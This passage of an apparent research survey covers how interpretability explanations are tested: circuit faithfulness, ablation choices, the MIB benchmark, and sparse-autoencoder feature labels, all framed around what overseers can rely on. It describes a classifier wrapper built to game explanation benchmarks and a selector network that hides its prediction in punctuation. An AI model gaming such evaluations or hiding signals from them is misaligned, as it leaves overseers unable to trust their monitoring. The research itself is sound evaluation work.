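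One head stood out because keeping only 16 of its 64 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. It appeared to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and makes the model more likely to repeat what came next. An average over all the heads would make this one easy to miss.

Friedman and colleagues found no gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, possibly because other clues in real code indicate which bracket comes next. They also found none when they tested a model that translates simple instructions into actions on longer instructions containing "jump", a verb that had appeared only on its own in the training data.

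### Why simplifications lose the difficult parts

Simplifying activations by variance assumes that whatever varies most in them matters most to the computation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) show in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that this can be false. They trained a small network on 32 binary inputs to give two answers. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard answer was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy answer accounted for far more of the variance in its activations.

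When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions with the most variance in the network's activations, the easy answer remained perfectly accurate, but the hard one fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four directions. A plot of the top two directions shows two clear clusters, one for each value of the easy answer, and no sign that the network computes anything else. Yet both answers counted equally in the task. The researchers could flip either answer without changing the other by shifting the activations along that answer's direction, and the hard answer needed a smaller shift.

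They suggest that this bias may explain the gaps in the bracket experiments, which is plausible but unproven. Andrew Lampinen worked on both papers. Properties that were rare in the training data also accounted for less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. If large language models have the same bias, summaries of their activations are most likely to omit computations that are complicated or seldom needed, which may include the ones overseers most want to know about.

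The bias did not always hold. One type of image classifier represented shape most strongly, although colour was easier to learn, and some combinations of training settings slightly reversed the bias. Lampinen and colleagues also warn that sparse autoencoders may neglect important features, because their training rewards them for reconstructing whatever varies most. They inferred this from the training method and did not test it.

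### Predicting new behaviour from internals

Internal structure can still help predict what a model will do on new inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of round brackets was valid. Two rules fit every training example. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket. The string `)(` is valid only under the counting rule, and the training data contained no strings like it. All the models were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in the training data, but on strings like `)(` some followed the counting rule, some came close to the nesting rule, and others did something else.

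Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that, on familiar strings, picked out the positions where more brackets had closed than opened. They expected models with such a head to follow the nesting rule, meaning that they would apply it to more than half of the unfamiliar strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with the head followed the rule, and 68% of those that followed the rule had the head.

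A second experiment used 79 models that turn English statements into questions. These models could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. A similar attention pattern predicted the second rule, and the corresponding figures were 76% and 85%. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the second rule, so always predicting that rule would have been right about 67% of the time. Looking for the attention head would have raised this only to about 72%.

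In the bracket experiment, Li and colleagues also compared the heads with a predictor that is easier to obtain, the settings used to build and train each model. They scored both by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen nesting model ranks above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is chance. On models set aside for testing, the settings scored 0.95 and the heads 0.85. But when they set aside every model with a particular combination of settings, the settings fell to 0.54 and the heads to 0.73, so the heads were most useful for models unlike those already studied.

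The heads predicted the nesting rule but did not always help to carry it out. Flattening the attention, so that every earlier position received equal weight, weakened the nesting behaviour in models with one type of head and strengthened it in models with another. In the question models, ablating the heads changed almost nothing. An overseer could therefore use a component to predict a behaviour correctly, switch that component off, and end up with more of the behaviour. A test on familiar inputs would have given little warning, because flattening the attention reduced accuracy there by only 0.6% on average.

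Familiar inputs can also conceal how a model treats unfamiliar ones. Eighteen of the one-layer models judged the validity of unfamiliar strings by the first bracket alone. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have produced many errors there. None of the one-layer models had the heads that Li and colleagues were looking for, which correctly suggests that these 18 don't follow the nesting rule but doesn't show what they do instead. The experimenters also knew the two main candidate rules in advance and had hundreds of models to check their predictions on, whereas an overseer usually has one model and no list of the rules it might have learned.

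### Testing a summary before relying on it

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue mainly that researchers should study how training produces behaviour, instead of only examining finished models. They also propose testing interpretations under controlled distribution shift. The tester chooses inputs on which the supposed mechanism should still work but easier shortcuts fail, then checks whether the interpretation predicts what the model does. *Position* cites Li and colleagues' experiments as confirming a link between attention patterns and behaviour. Naomi Saphra is an author of both papers. The ablations, however, show that such a link need not be a simple causal one.

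Li and colleagues consider prediction valuable even when the interpretation doesn't identify the true mechanism, whereas Biderman and colleagues think a predictor that explains nothing falls short of science.

A simplified model is fairly easy to test because the original is available for comparison. An overseer can run both on the same inputs, measure their agreement separately for each type of input, and report the lowest figure beside the average. The inputs should include several kinds of shift, since one-hot attention failed only on depth. Each type also needs enough examples, because if the two models agree on all 20 examples of a rare type, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 14% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 examples with no disagreement. The test still covers only the types of input that somebody thought to include.

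It is unclear how large these gaps are in frontier models. The models in question have about 19 million parameters each, which makes them thousands of times smaller than the leading systems. Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time, and they suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger errors. But the gaps were small where the immediate context was enough to predict the next character, and much ordinary writing may be like that. Copying a long account number or applying an exact permission rule seems closer to the bracket task.

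Researchers could measure these gaps in a large model without knowing its true algorithm, because they only need to compare the model's outputs with those of the simplified version. The study by Li and colleagues would be much harder to repeat at that scale, because it relied on hundreds of comparable models and no developer trains a frontier model hundreds of times. Li and colleagues also expect individual attention heads to matter less in larger models, so the signal they used may be weaker there.

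## Measuring whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers can test a simplified model by comparing its answers with the original's. They have to test a set of highlighted words or a list of attention heads indirectly, because these give no answers to compare. They remove the parts that the explanation marks as important, or remove everything else, and measure how much the original model's output changes. Papers often report the result simply as "faithfulness", but a different method of removal can turn a good score into a bad one.

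### Removing the highlighted words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, set out two scores for explanations that highlight part of a text. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the highlighted words disappear. Sufficiency is the fall when only the highlighted words remain:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

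Here $x$ is the text, $r$ is the highlighted part, $x \setminus r$ is the text without that part, and $m(\cdot)_j$ is the probability the model gives to class $j$, the class it predicts for the full text.

Suppose a model is 0.90 confident that a film review is negative. Its confidence is 0.30 without the highlighted words and 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both scores are good, because a faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

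Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can disagree. If the review contains both "dreadful" and "tedious", and either word is enough for the model, an explanation that highlights only "dreadful" gets a sufficiency score near 0, which looks excellent. Its comprehensiveness score is also near 0, which looks terrible, because "tedious" keeps the model's confidence up when "dreadful" is removed. This is the overdetermination problem again, and an overseer who sees both scores might notice it.

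Attribution methods give every word a number, so the tester must choose how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues average results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words instead of relying on one cut-off. Deletion and insertion curves use the whole ranking. For a deletion curve, the tester removes words or pixels in order of importance and plots the model's confidence after each step. If confidence goes 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 under one ranking and 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 under another, the curves have average heights of 0.40 and 0.60, and the lower one is better. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and adds the most important parts first, so a higher curve is better.

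These scores mean little without a baseline for comparison. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found a comprehensiveness of 0.19 for LIME, 0.13 for attention weights and 0.06 for words ranked at random. On a fact-checking dataset, LIME scored 0.21, attention weights 0.037 and random words 0.034. Attention weights and random words also had identical sufficiency on that dataset, so the weights were almost useless as a guide to what the model needed. On the film reviews, attention weights scored highest for agreement with the words that people had marked as evidence, which is a measure of plausibility.

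### Inputs the model never saw

When the key words are cut out of a review, the model's confidence may fall because the evidence is gone, or because the model was never trained on text with such gaps and behaves oddly.

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed how a model can be built to score well on these benchmarks. They trained a detector to distinguish whole texts from texts containing only the highlighted words and texts with those words removed, then wrapped it around an ordinary classifier. The wrapper passed whole texts to the classifier as usual. For the other two kinds, it ignored the classifier and returned whatever confidence would give the best score.

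On film reviews, wrapping the classifier raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89. The classifier's accuracy score on whole reviews stayed at 92.4, and the explanations of those reviews were essentially unchanged. Wrapping even raised the comprehensiveness of randomly highlighted words from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME got with the unwrapped classifier.

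The experiment shows that the scores depend on how a model treats mutilated texts, which doesn't matter to the system's users. Two models that behave identically on real reviews can get very different scores for the same explanations. The experiment doesn't show that published scores are inflated, because no honest developer would build this wrapper on purpose. But a developer who trains a model to score well might produce something like it by accident.

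Hooker and colleagues addressed this problem in 2019 with a test called remove and retrain (ROAR). The tester deletes the features that the explanation ranks as most important from every training and test example, trains a new model on the remaining data, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on examples with gaps, a drop in accuracy can no longer be explained by the gaps being unfamiliar.

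With ROAR, testing four attribution methods at five levels of deletion means training 20 new models, which is infeasible for a frontier system. Hsia and colleagues raise the deeper objection that the retrained model is no longer the model that needed explaining. For example, the classifier that told wolves from huskies did so by the snow. If a tester deletes the snow from all the training photographs, a new classifier might learn to use the animals' faces and do just as well. ROAR would then give a bad score to "it looks at the snow", although this is the correct explanation of the original classifier.

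Hase and colleagues suggested adding randomly masked copies of the training examples when first training a model, so that masked inputs resemble its training data. The tested model is then the same as the deployed one, but the developer has to plan for this before training, so an outside auditor who receives a finished model can't use the method.

Another repair, EVAL-X, was designed for systems in which one network selects some words from a text and a second classifies the text from those words alone. The first network can encode its own prediction in the selection, for example by choosing a full stop when it predicts that a review is positive and a comma when it predicts that it is negative. The second network learns the code, so the "explanation" contains no evidence for the classification. EVAL-X uses a separate model, trained on randomly masked texts, to detect such codes. Hsia and colleagues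 found two simple codes that this model scored as optimal.

### How much of the model's behaviour a circuit recovers

Testers of circuits ablate parts of the network instead of the input. They keep the circuit, ablate everything else, and ask how much of the model's performance survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

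where $m$ measures performance, $N$ is the full network, $C$ is the network with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated.

The most studied example is the repeated-name task that Sutter and colleagues used. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should write "Mary". Performance here is the logit difference, the raw score that the model gives "Mary" minus the raw score it gives "John". If this is 4 for the full network, −1 with everything ablated and 3 for the circuit, then

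$$f = \frac{3-(-1)}{4-(-1)} = 0.8$$

so the circuit recovers 80% of the performance. Wang and colleagues, who published a well-known circuit for this task in 2023, used a simpler formula that divides the circuit's logit difference by the full network's. The same circuit would then score 3/4, or 75%.

The order of averaging creates another ambiguity. Suppose the full network has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Computing the percentage for each prompt gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Both calculations are valid, but only the second makes the circuit look stronger than the full network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found the same pattern in Wang and colleagues' circuit, where averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores.

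### The ablation decides the task

The choice of what to put in place of an ablated activation matters even more. There are four common options:

- Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over some set of prompts.
- Resample ablation uses its activation on one other prompt, such as the same sentence with different names.
- Noise corruption adds random numbers to the input and uses the activations that result.

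Zero ablation removes all the information a component carries, while mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies between prompts. In the name task, every prompt calls for a name, so a component that signals "a name comes next" will send much the same signal after resample ablation. Resample ablation therefore tests only how the model chooses which name to produce, whereas zero ablation also tests how it decides to produce a name.

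Miller and colleagues demonstrate this in a tiny transformer compiled from a program rather than trained, so the correct circuit is known. The network calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries position information needed for this calculation. Position 5 is position 5 in every text, so resampling leaves the information intact, and a circuit without the connection scores perfectly. Zero ablation removes the information, so the same circuit fails.

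Earlier researchers made this mistake when they defined the correct circuits for two such networks by zero ablation but tested three automatic search methods that used or approximated resampling. All three methods seemed to make errors. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuits by resampling too, all three found them perfectly.

They also retested the 2023 circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters. Wang and colleagues had reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference when they mean-ablated whole components outside it, taking account of positions in the sentence. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and also fell when the ablation ignored the positions the circuit specified. Ablating the individual connections outside the circuit, which matches its published description better, pushed the median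 well over 100%. Some combinations of choices gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

Even with the method fixed, scores varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. The score is a ratio that becomes very large when the full model gives the two names nearly equal probability, so these outliers are weak evidence about the circuit. The variation among the other prompts is more worrying, because the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

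The choice of ablation also affects which components researchers find. In activation patching, researchers run the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", run it again on a corrupted prompt, then repeat the corrupted run with one component's activation restored from the original. If the answer returns to "Paris", that component seems to matter. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting the prompt: adding noise to the words "Eiffel Tower", and swapping them for "Colosseum". In GPT-2 XL, adding noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16, while swapping the words produced a peak two to five times lower, which a reader of the chart could easily miss.

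On the name task, the two kinds of corruption identified different attention heads. Under noise, one head in the first layer appeared to hurt performance, although Wang and colleagues had good evidence that it helps by flagging the repeated name. Its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, probably because the noise put the head in a state that never occurs in normal use. Zhang and Nanda therefore prefer swapping words, but they don't dismiss the results from noise. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peaks.

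### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Patching a whole component is crude because it may carry many concepts, so researchers often patch only one direction in its activations. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can change the output in the expected way even when the model doesn't store the concept along that direction.

The failure requires both a disconnected direction, which varies with the concept but which no later part of the network uses, and a dormant direction, which could affect the output but hardly varies in normal use. In a toy example with one number for each direction, the disconnected number is +1 for prompts about France and −1 for prompts about Italy, and the dormant number is 0 for both. The activations are then (1, 0) for France and (−1, 0) for Italy.

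A researcher patches the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ from the France prompt into the Italy prompt. The two activations have components of $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, a difference of $\sqrt{2}$, so the patched activation is

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0, 1)$$

The patch has changed the dormant number from 0 to 1, a value that no real prompt produces. If a 1 there causes later layers to output "Paris", the patch will appear to work. But the model never distinguishes France from Italy this way. It must use some other mechanism, which an overseer who monitored the diagonal direction would miss.

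In the toy case, patching each number separately exposes the problem, because neither patch changes the output. Nothing uses the disconnected number, and the dormant number is 0 in both prompts. Searching over several directions at once does not prevent this problem, because an illusory direction can be combined with others that barely vary to form a larger illusory subspace.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, and that the illusions reported in practice come from the way the experimenters trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is partly about what "the model uses this direction" should mean. Whether part of a direction is dormant may not matter to someone who only wants to steer the output, but it matters to someone who wants to detect what the model is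 representing in normal use, because the dormant part carries no signal then.

### Common tests and planted circuits

Until recently, nearly every paper on circuits tested faithfulness in its own way. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, standardizes the prompts, the replacement prompts and the metrics, and keeps a private test set. It covers four tasks (the name task, two-digit arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question) on four language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

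MIB scores a search method on circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections up to all of them. The main score, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the faithfulness curve and the line $f = 1$:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the connections. Zero is perfect. Random circuits scored about 0.7, and the best methods scored between 0.00 and 0.06 on most combinations of task and model, though only 0.18 on the hardest questions. So the good methods do find something that chance doesn't.

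The score is less informative about small circuits, which are the ones people can read. A method whose circuits recover nothing at 2% of the connections and everything at 5% would still score about 0.03, because those sizes are such a small part of the range from 0 to 1.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to perform the name task with a circuit they had chosen in advance. They could then check directly whether each method ranked that circuit's connections above the others. The table compares these results with the distance on the same task in GPT-2 small, where nobody knows the true circuit.

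| Method | Planted circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small (CMD, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Fast approximation, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Fast approximation, resample ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Refined approximation, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Refined approximation, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
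| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Exact patching measures what the other methods estimate. It had the best distance on GPT-2 small but did worse than chance at ranking the planted connections. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is slow. It also tests connections one at a time, and the results may not predict the effect of removing many at once. Information flow routes, which only compares the vectors that components write and read, had a poor distance on GPT-2 small but found the planted connections as well as one of the leading methods did.

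The table can't show that the distance is a bad measure, because it covers two different networks and only one planted circuit. But an overseer who chose a method by its distance on GPT-2 small would have had no assurance that it finds the right connections elsewhere. A cleaner test would compute both scores on many planted circuits.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition that attracted eight new circuit methods from three teams. Some improved on the earlier scores, for instance by averaging several methods. One team resampled the training examples and found that some connections seemed to help the task in one sample and hurt it in another. A method that included dropping these unstable connections lowered the distance in several cases but did much worse than earlier methods on one set of multiple-choice questions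 (0.45 against 0.14 for the best-known earlier method). Another new method scored an excellent 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.57 on a different model doing the same task. The published results don't include scores for the new methods on the planted circuit, so it isn't known whether they are better at finding true connections or only at scoring well.

The competition's second score was the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better. Several methods scored above 2 on the name task, which means their circuits favour the right name, on average, more than twice as strongly as the whole model does. Such circuits are useful for finding what helps the model succeed, but overseers can't infer from a high score that the circuit behaves like the model.

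MIB's other track tests whether researchers can locate a known concept in the activations, using interchange interventions. In one test, the 8-billion-parameter model answered simple multiple-choice questions, and the concept was the position of the right answer. A method that learns directions from examples of the concept averaged 77% across layers, compared with 66% for selecting from the raw activations and 58% for selecting from the features of a public sparse autoencoder. Across the tasks, sparse autoencoders generally did no better than raw activations. Their features are learned without information about which concept to look for, which makes the task harder than it is for the method that learns directions, but raw activations have the same disadvantage. For two-digit addition, no method found convincing evidence of a "carry the one" step. The models may not have one, or may represent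 it in a form these methods can't find.

### High scores for corrupted explanations

Explanations can pass some tests even after losing part of their meaning. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) studied property inference in *LLMs Explain't*. In this method, researchers train a simple model to predict the properties people list for a word, such as "has fur", from the list of numbers a language model assigns to that word. Researchers usually take good predictions as evidence that the language model has learned these properties.

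Abdelhalim and colleagues repeated the exercise with damaged properties. On a dataset of 541 concepts, the score with the real properties was 0.25, close to the ceiling of 0.27 that the method reaches when it predicts the properties from themselves. When they replaced each concept's true categories with random ones, so that a dog might count as a vehicle, the score fell only to 0.23. Shuffling the properties reduced it to 0.10, and using fully random values reduced it to 0.01.

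The shuffled scores were much lower than the real ones, at 0.10 against 0.25 and, on another dataset, 0.30 against 0.74, so the method clearly detects some real structure, although the paper describes the scores as nearly the same. The category result is more damaging, because an overseer who relied on the total score would hardly notice that the categories were nonsense. That result is partly innocent, since the other properties were left intact and the method could still predict them. Scoring the categories separately would show whether the language model represents them.

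Metrics that score text descriptions of single neurons have similar weaknesses. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 of these metrics, and only five passed two basic checks of whether the score drops when a description becomes too narrow or too broad.

### What an overseer can conclude from a score

The 87% for the 2023 circuit comes from a test on GPT-2 small, using name-task sentences from 15 templates. Replacing everything outside the circuit with its average activation over similar sentences with three different names left the model's average preference for the right name at 87% of its usual size. An overseer can rely on that result, but it doesn't show that we understand 87% of how the model tracks names, or anything about how it handles names in a long email thread.

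A faithfulness score can change with the type of ablation and the inputs, so a report should describe both. It should state where the replacement activations came from and whether the tester ablated components or connections. It should also give separate scores for different kinds of input, because a single average hides the differences between them. For example, the 2023 circuit scored consistently higher on sentences with the names in one order than in the other.

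The report also needs a null baseline, such as randomly highlighted words or a random circuit of the same size. On the fact-checking data, such a baseline showed that attention weights did no better than random words. For a claim about what a model has learned, randomly initialised networks are a useful second baseline.

Uncertainty estimates should cover both the choice of prompts and the explanation itself. One of MIB's private test sets has only 50 questions, and an accuracy of 90% on 50 independent questions has a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%. Repeating the search for an explanation on resampled data, as one team did in the competition, shows which connections would still be found with different examples.

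## Feature labels and how they are scored

Anyone can read a feature label such as "drug doses: active" on a dashboard, while reading a list of attention heads takes some training. An automated process writes and scores these labels. People check few of the results because a typical dictionary has between 16,384 and 262,144 features. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that researchers who inspect features by hand often look at only about a hundred.

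### From activations to a label

The features come from an SAE, which approximates each activation $x$ by a sum:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $z_j$ is how strongly the feature is active on this input, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts the directions, and the encoder that calculates the strengths, so that the sum is close to $x$ while nearly all the $z_j$ are zero. It doesn't reward features for having a meaning. Researchers hope that if each activation can be rebuilt from just a few of these directions, they are also the directions the model uses.

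To label a feature, a program runs the model over a large body of text and records the feature's strength on each token, which is a word or part of a word. A language model then reads perhaps 15 or 20 of the strongest examples and describes what they share. The label might be "mathematics" for a feature that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", or "misspelled words" for one that responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve".

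A good label is of little use if the feature comes from a poor dictionary. Developers often judge a dictionary by explained variance, which is calculated like the $R^2$ of a surrogate and has the same weakness. In many language models, a few extremely large activations put most of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reproduces this direction well gets a high score even if it reproduces the rest poorly. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 that left only 0.4% of the variance unexplained. But 97% of the variance lay along one direction, so the SAE missed about 0.4/3, or 13%, of the remainder. On a larger model, Qwen-2.5-7B, an SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the remainder.

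The dominant direction also distorts lists of "important" features. Delisle and Tan scored each feature's importance by ablating it and measuring how much worse the model then predicted text. They then trained a second SAE on the same GPT-2 activations from a different random start. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in the second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. Each SAE had built the dominant direction from a different set of features. The other components of these features cancelled out, and ablating one feature broke the cancellation. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features had a match in the affected models. Two Gemma models, in which the direction was less dominant, didn't have the problem to begin with.

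### Three ways to score a label

In simulation, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced for single neurons in 2023, a language model reads the label and predicts how active the feature will be on every token of some test passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted strengths $\hat{a}_t$ and the real ones $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

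Suppose a feature is active only on "dog" in "The dog chased a ball". The simulator predicts activity only on "dog" if the label is "animals", so the correlation between predicted and actual activity is 1. If the label is "nouns", it predicts equal activity on "dog" and "ball", and the correlation falls to 0.61.

Paulo and colleagues later added two tests that take less compute. In detection, the scoring model reads a whole passage and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens fit the label. Both tests mix passages that activate the feature with passages that don't. Researchers often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on the two kinds of passage, so random guessing scores 0.5. A label with a high detection score and a low fuzzing score probably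 describes the right topic but not which words activate the feature.

The choice of test examples can determine which label scores highest. Oikarinen and colleagues, who found that most metrics failed their two checks, illustrate this with a neuron that responds to pets. If the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the neuron is active on three of the six.

| Label | Activating images that fit the label | Images fitting the label that activate the neuron | Overlap |
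|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Researchers often check a label by showing people the examples that activate the neuron most strongly and asking whether the label fits. This measures only the first column, where "animal" does as well as "pet". The overlap column shows the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either, and only "pet" gets full marks. The overlap score and plain correlation each passed both checks, but correlation failed when Oikarinen and colleagues computed it on a mixture of top examples and random ones, which is how Bills and colleagues sampled their test passages.

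### What the strongest examples leave out

A label based on the strongest examples describes the feature at its most active. Weaker activations may have a different pattern, and the model that writes the label is given no examples of them. Kim and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing a feature's activations into four bands of strength and taking five examples from each.

The examples also depend on the text the program searched. In a 2021 study of BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues warned that the explanation of a unit changes with the dataset used to find its top activations. If the search covers only English web pages, it provides no evidence that a label such as "legal disclaimers" fits what the feature does on Korean text or computer code.

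Exceptions to a label are harder to notice. In what Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption, a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary gaps where another feature is active instead. For example, a feature might respond to every common drug except aspirin, because a separate feature responds to aspirin. The examples that activate the first feature all mention drugs, so the label "drug names" looks perfect, but an overseer who uses that feature as an alarm will miss conversations in which aspirin is the only drug mentioned.

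Standard scoring would rarely detect that a feature is inactive on some passages that fit its label. If one passage in 10,000 mentions aspirin, a test with 50 randomly chosen non-activating passages has about a 0.5% chance of including one. A better test would search for passages that fit the label and check whether the feature is active on them. Kim and colleagues describe a related failure, incoherent splitting, in which two features divide a concept such as mathematics in no sensible way. Each feature looks fine alone, so scoring one at a time can't reveal the problem.

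### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations whose underlying directions they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. Then they trained four types of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 features and the correct average number of features active at once.

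When some directions appeared far more often than others, as happens in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Almost all the directions they found were among the most frequent. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the directions could be recovered in that setting. The other three found almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance, so their failure could not be detected from explained variance alone. The artificial directions occur independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text, so the percentages may not carry over. But the failure on rare directions is a problem for an overseer looking for rare behaviour.

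The same paper compares SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, with versions that kept some parts at or near their random starting values. One version froze the feature directions, and another froze the encoder's weights. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the directions move but kept their cosine similarity with their starting points at 0.8 or higher (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

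Besides measuring explained variance, Korznikov and colleagues ran three tests. The detection test evaluated the labels. The probing test picked the single feature that best separated examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, and trained a probe on it. The editing test swapped feature values between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says Parisians speak.

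| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Fully frozen parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 to 0.60 |
| Label accuracy | 0.90 | 0.87 | about 30% of features above 0.7 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.63 |

(The figure for label accuracy in the last column is for the frozen encoder only, and the types of SAE and numbers of active features vary a little across the table.)

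The near-ties all involve the soft-frozen version, which is only loosely random. Activations in this model have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps 0.8 similarity with its random start can still reach 0.6 with some meaningful direction, far above chance. The soft-frozen version's encoder was also free to learn. The comparison therefore shows that the tests can barely distinguish a dictionary with well-placed directions from one with poorly placed directions, though that is the main thing someone choosing a dictionary would want them to do. It doesn't show that trained SAEs have learned nothing.

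The frozen versions are more clearly random and mostly do worse, except in probing. Korznikov and colleagues note that, with 73,728 features to choose from, some will line up with almost any concept by luck. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general, and suggest that anyone proposing a new kind of SAE should show that it clearly beats these baselines.

Heap and colleagues (2026) randomised the language model instead of the SAE, and found that automated label scores don't distinguish trained from random transformers. This is probably for the same reason that probes could find sentiment in an untrained BERT. An SAE can find a feature that responds to "Tuesday" even in a random network, and "the word Tuesday" is then an accurate label, although the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays.

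### Scoring labels without reading them

A scorer can also do well without using the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that publishes SAE features with their labels and scores. Each test of a GPT-2 feature had 20 activating passages and five others. The software had cropped the activating passages to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activation, so the peak fell on the middle token in 91.3% of cases, and that token was nearly always marked. In the other five passages, the software had placed the marks by a fixed random procedure that almost never picked the middle token, so a scorer could often tell the two kinds of passage apart by checking whether that token was marked.

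Chen tried a rule that had no access to the label or the text and answered "yes" if the middle token was marked and "no" otherwise. Across 500 random features and 1,001 stored tests, its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

This figure depends on a reconstruction. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the current version of the code and inferred which version had produced the stored tests. If the marks on non-activating passages were scattered at random, the rule would score 0.880. That is still above 0.838, but the rule would win on only 523 of the 1,001 tests, which is compatible with chance (p = 0.16). A rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969, because non-activating passages had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9. So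 the tests leak the answer, even if the middle-token rule exaggerates how badly. The paper is a single-author preprint, and nobody seems to have replicated it yet.

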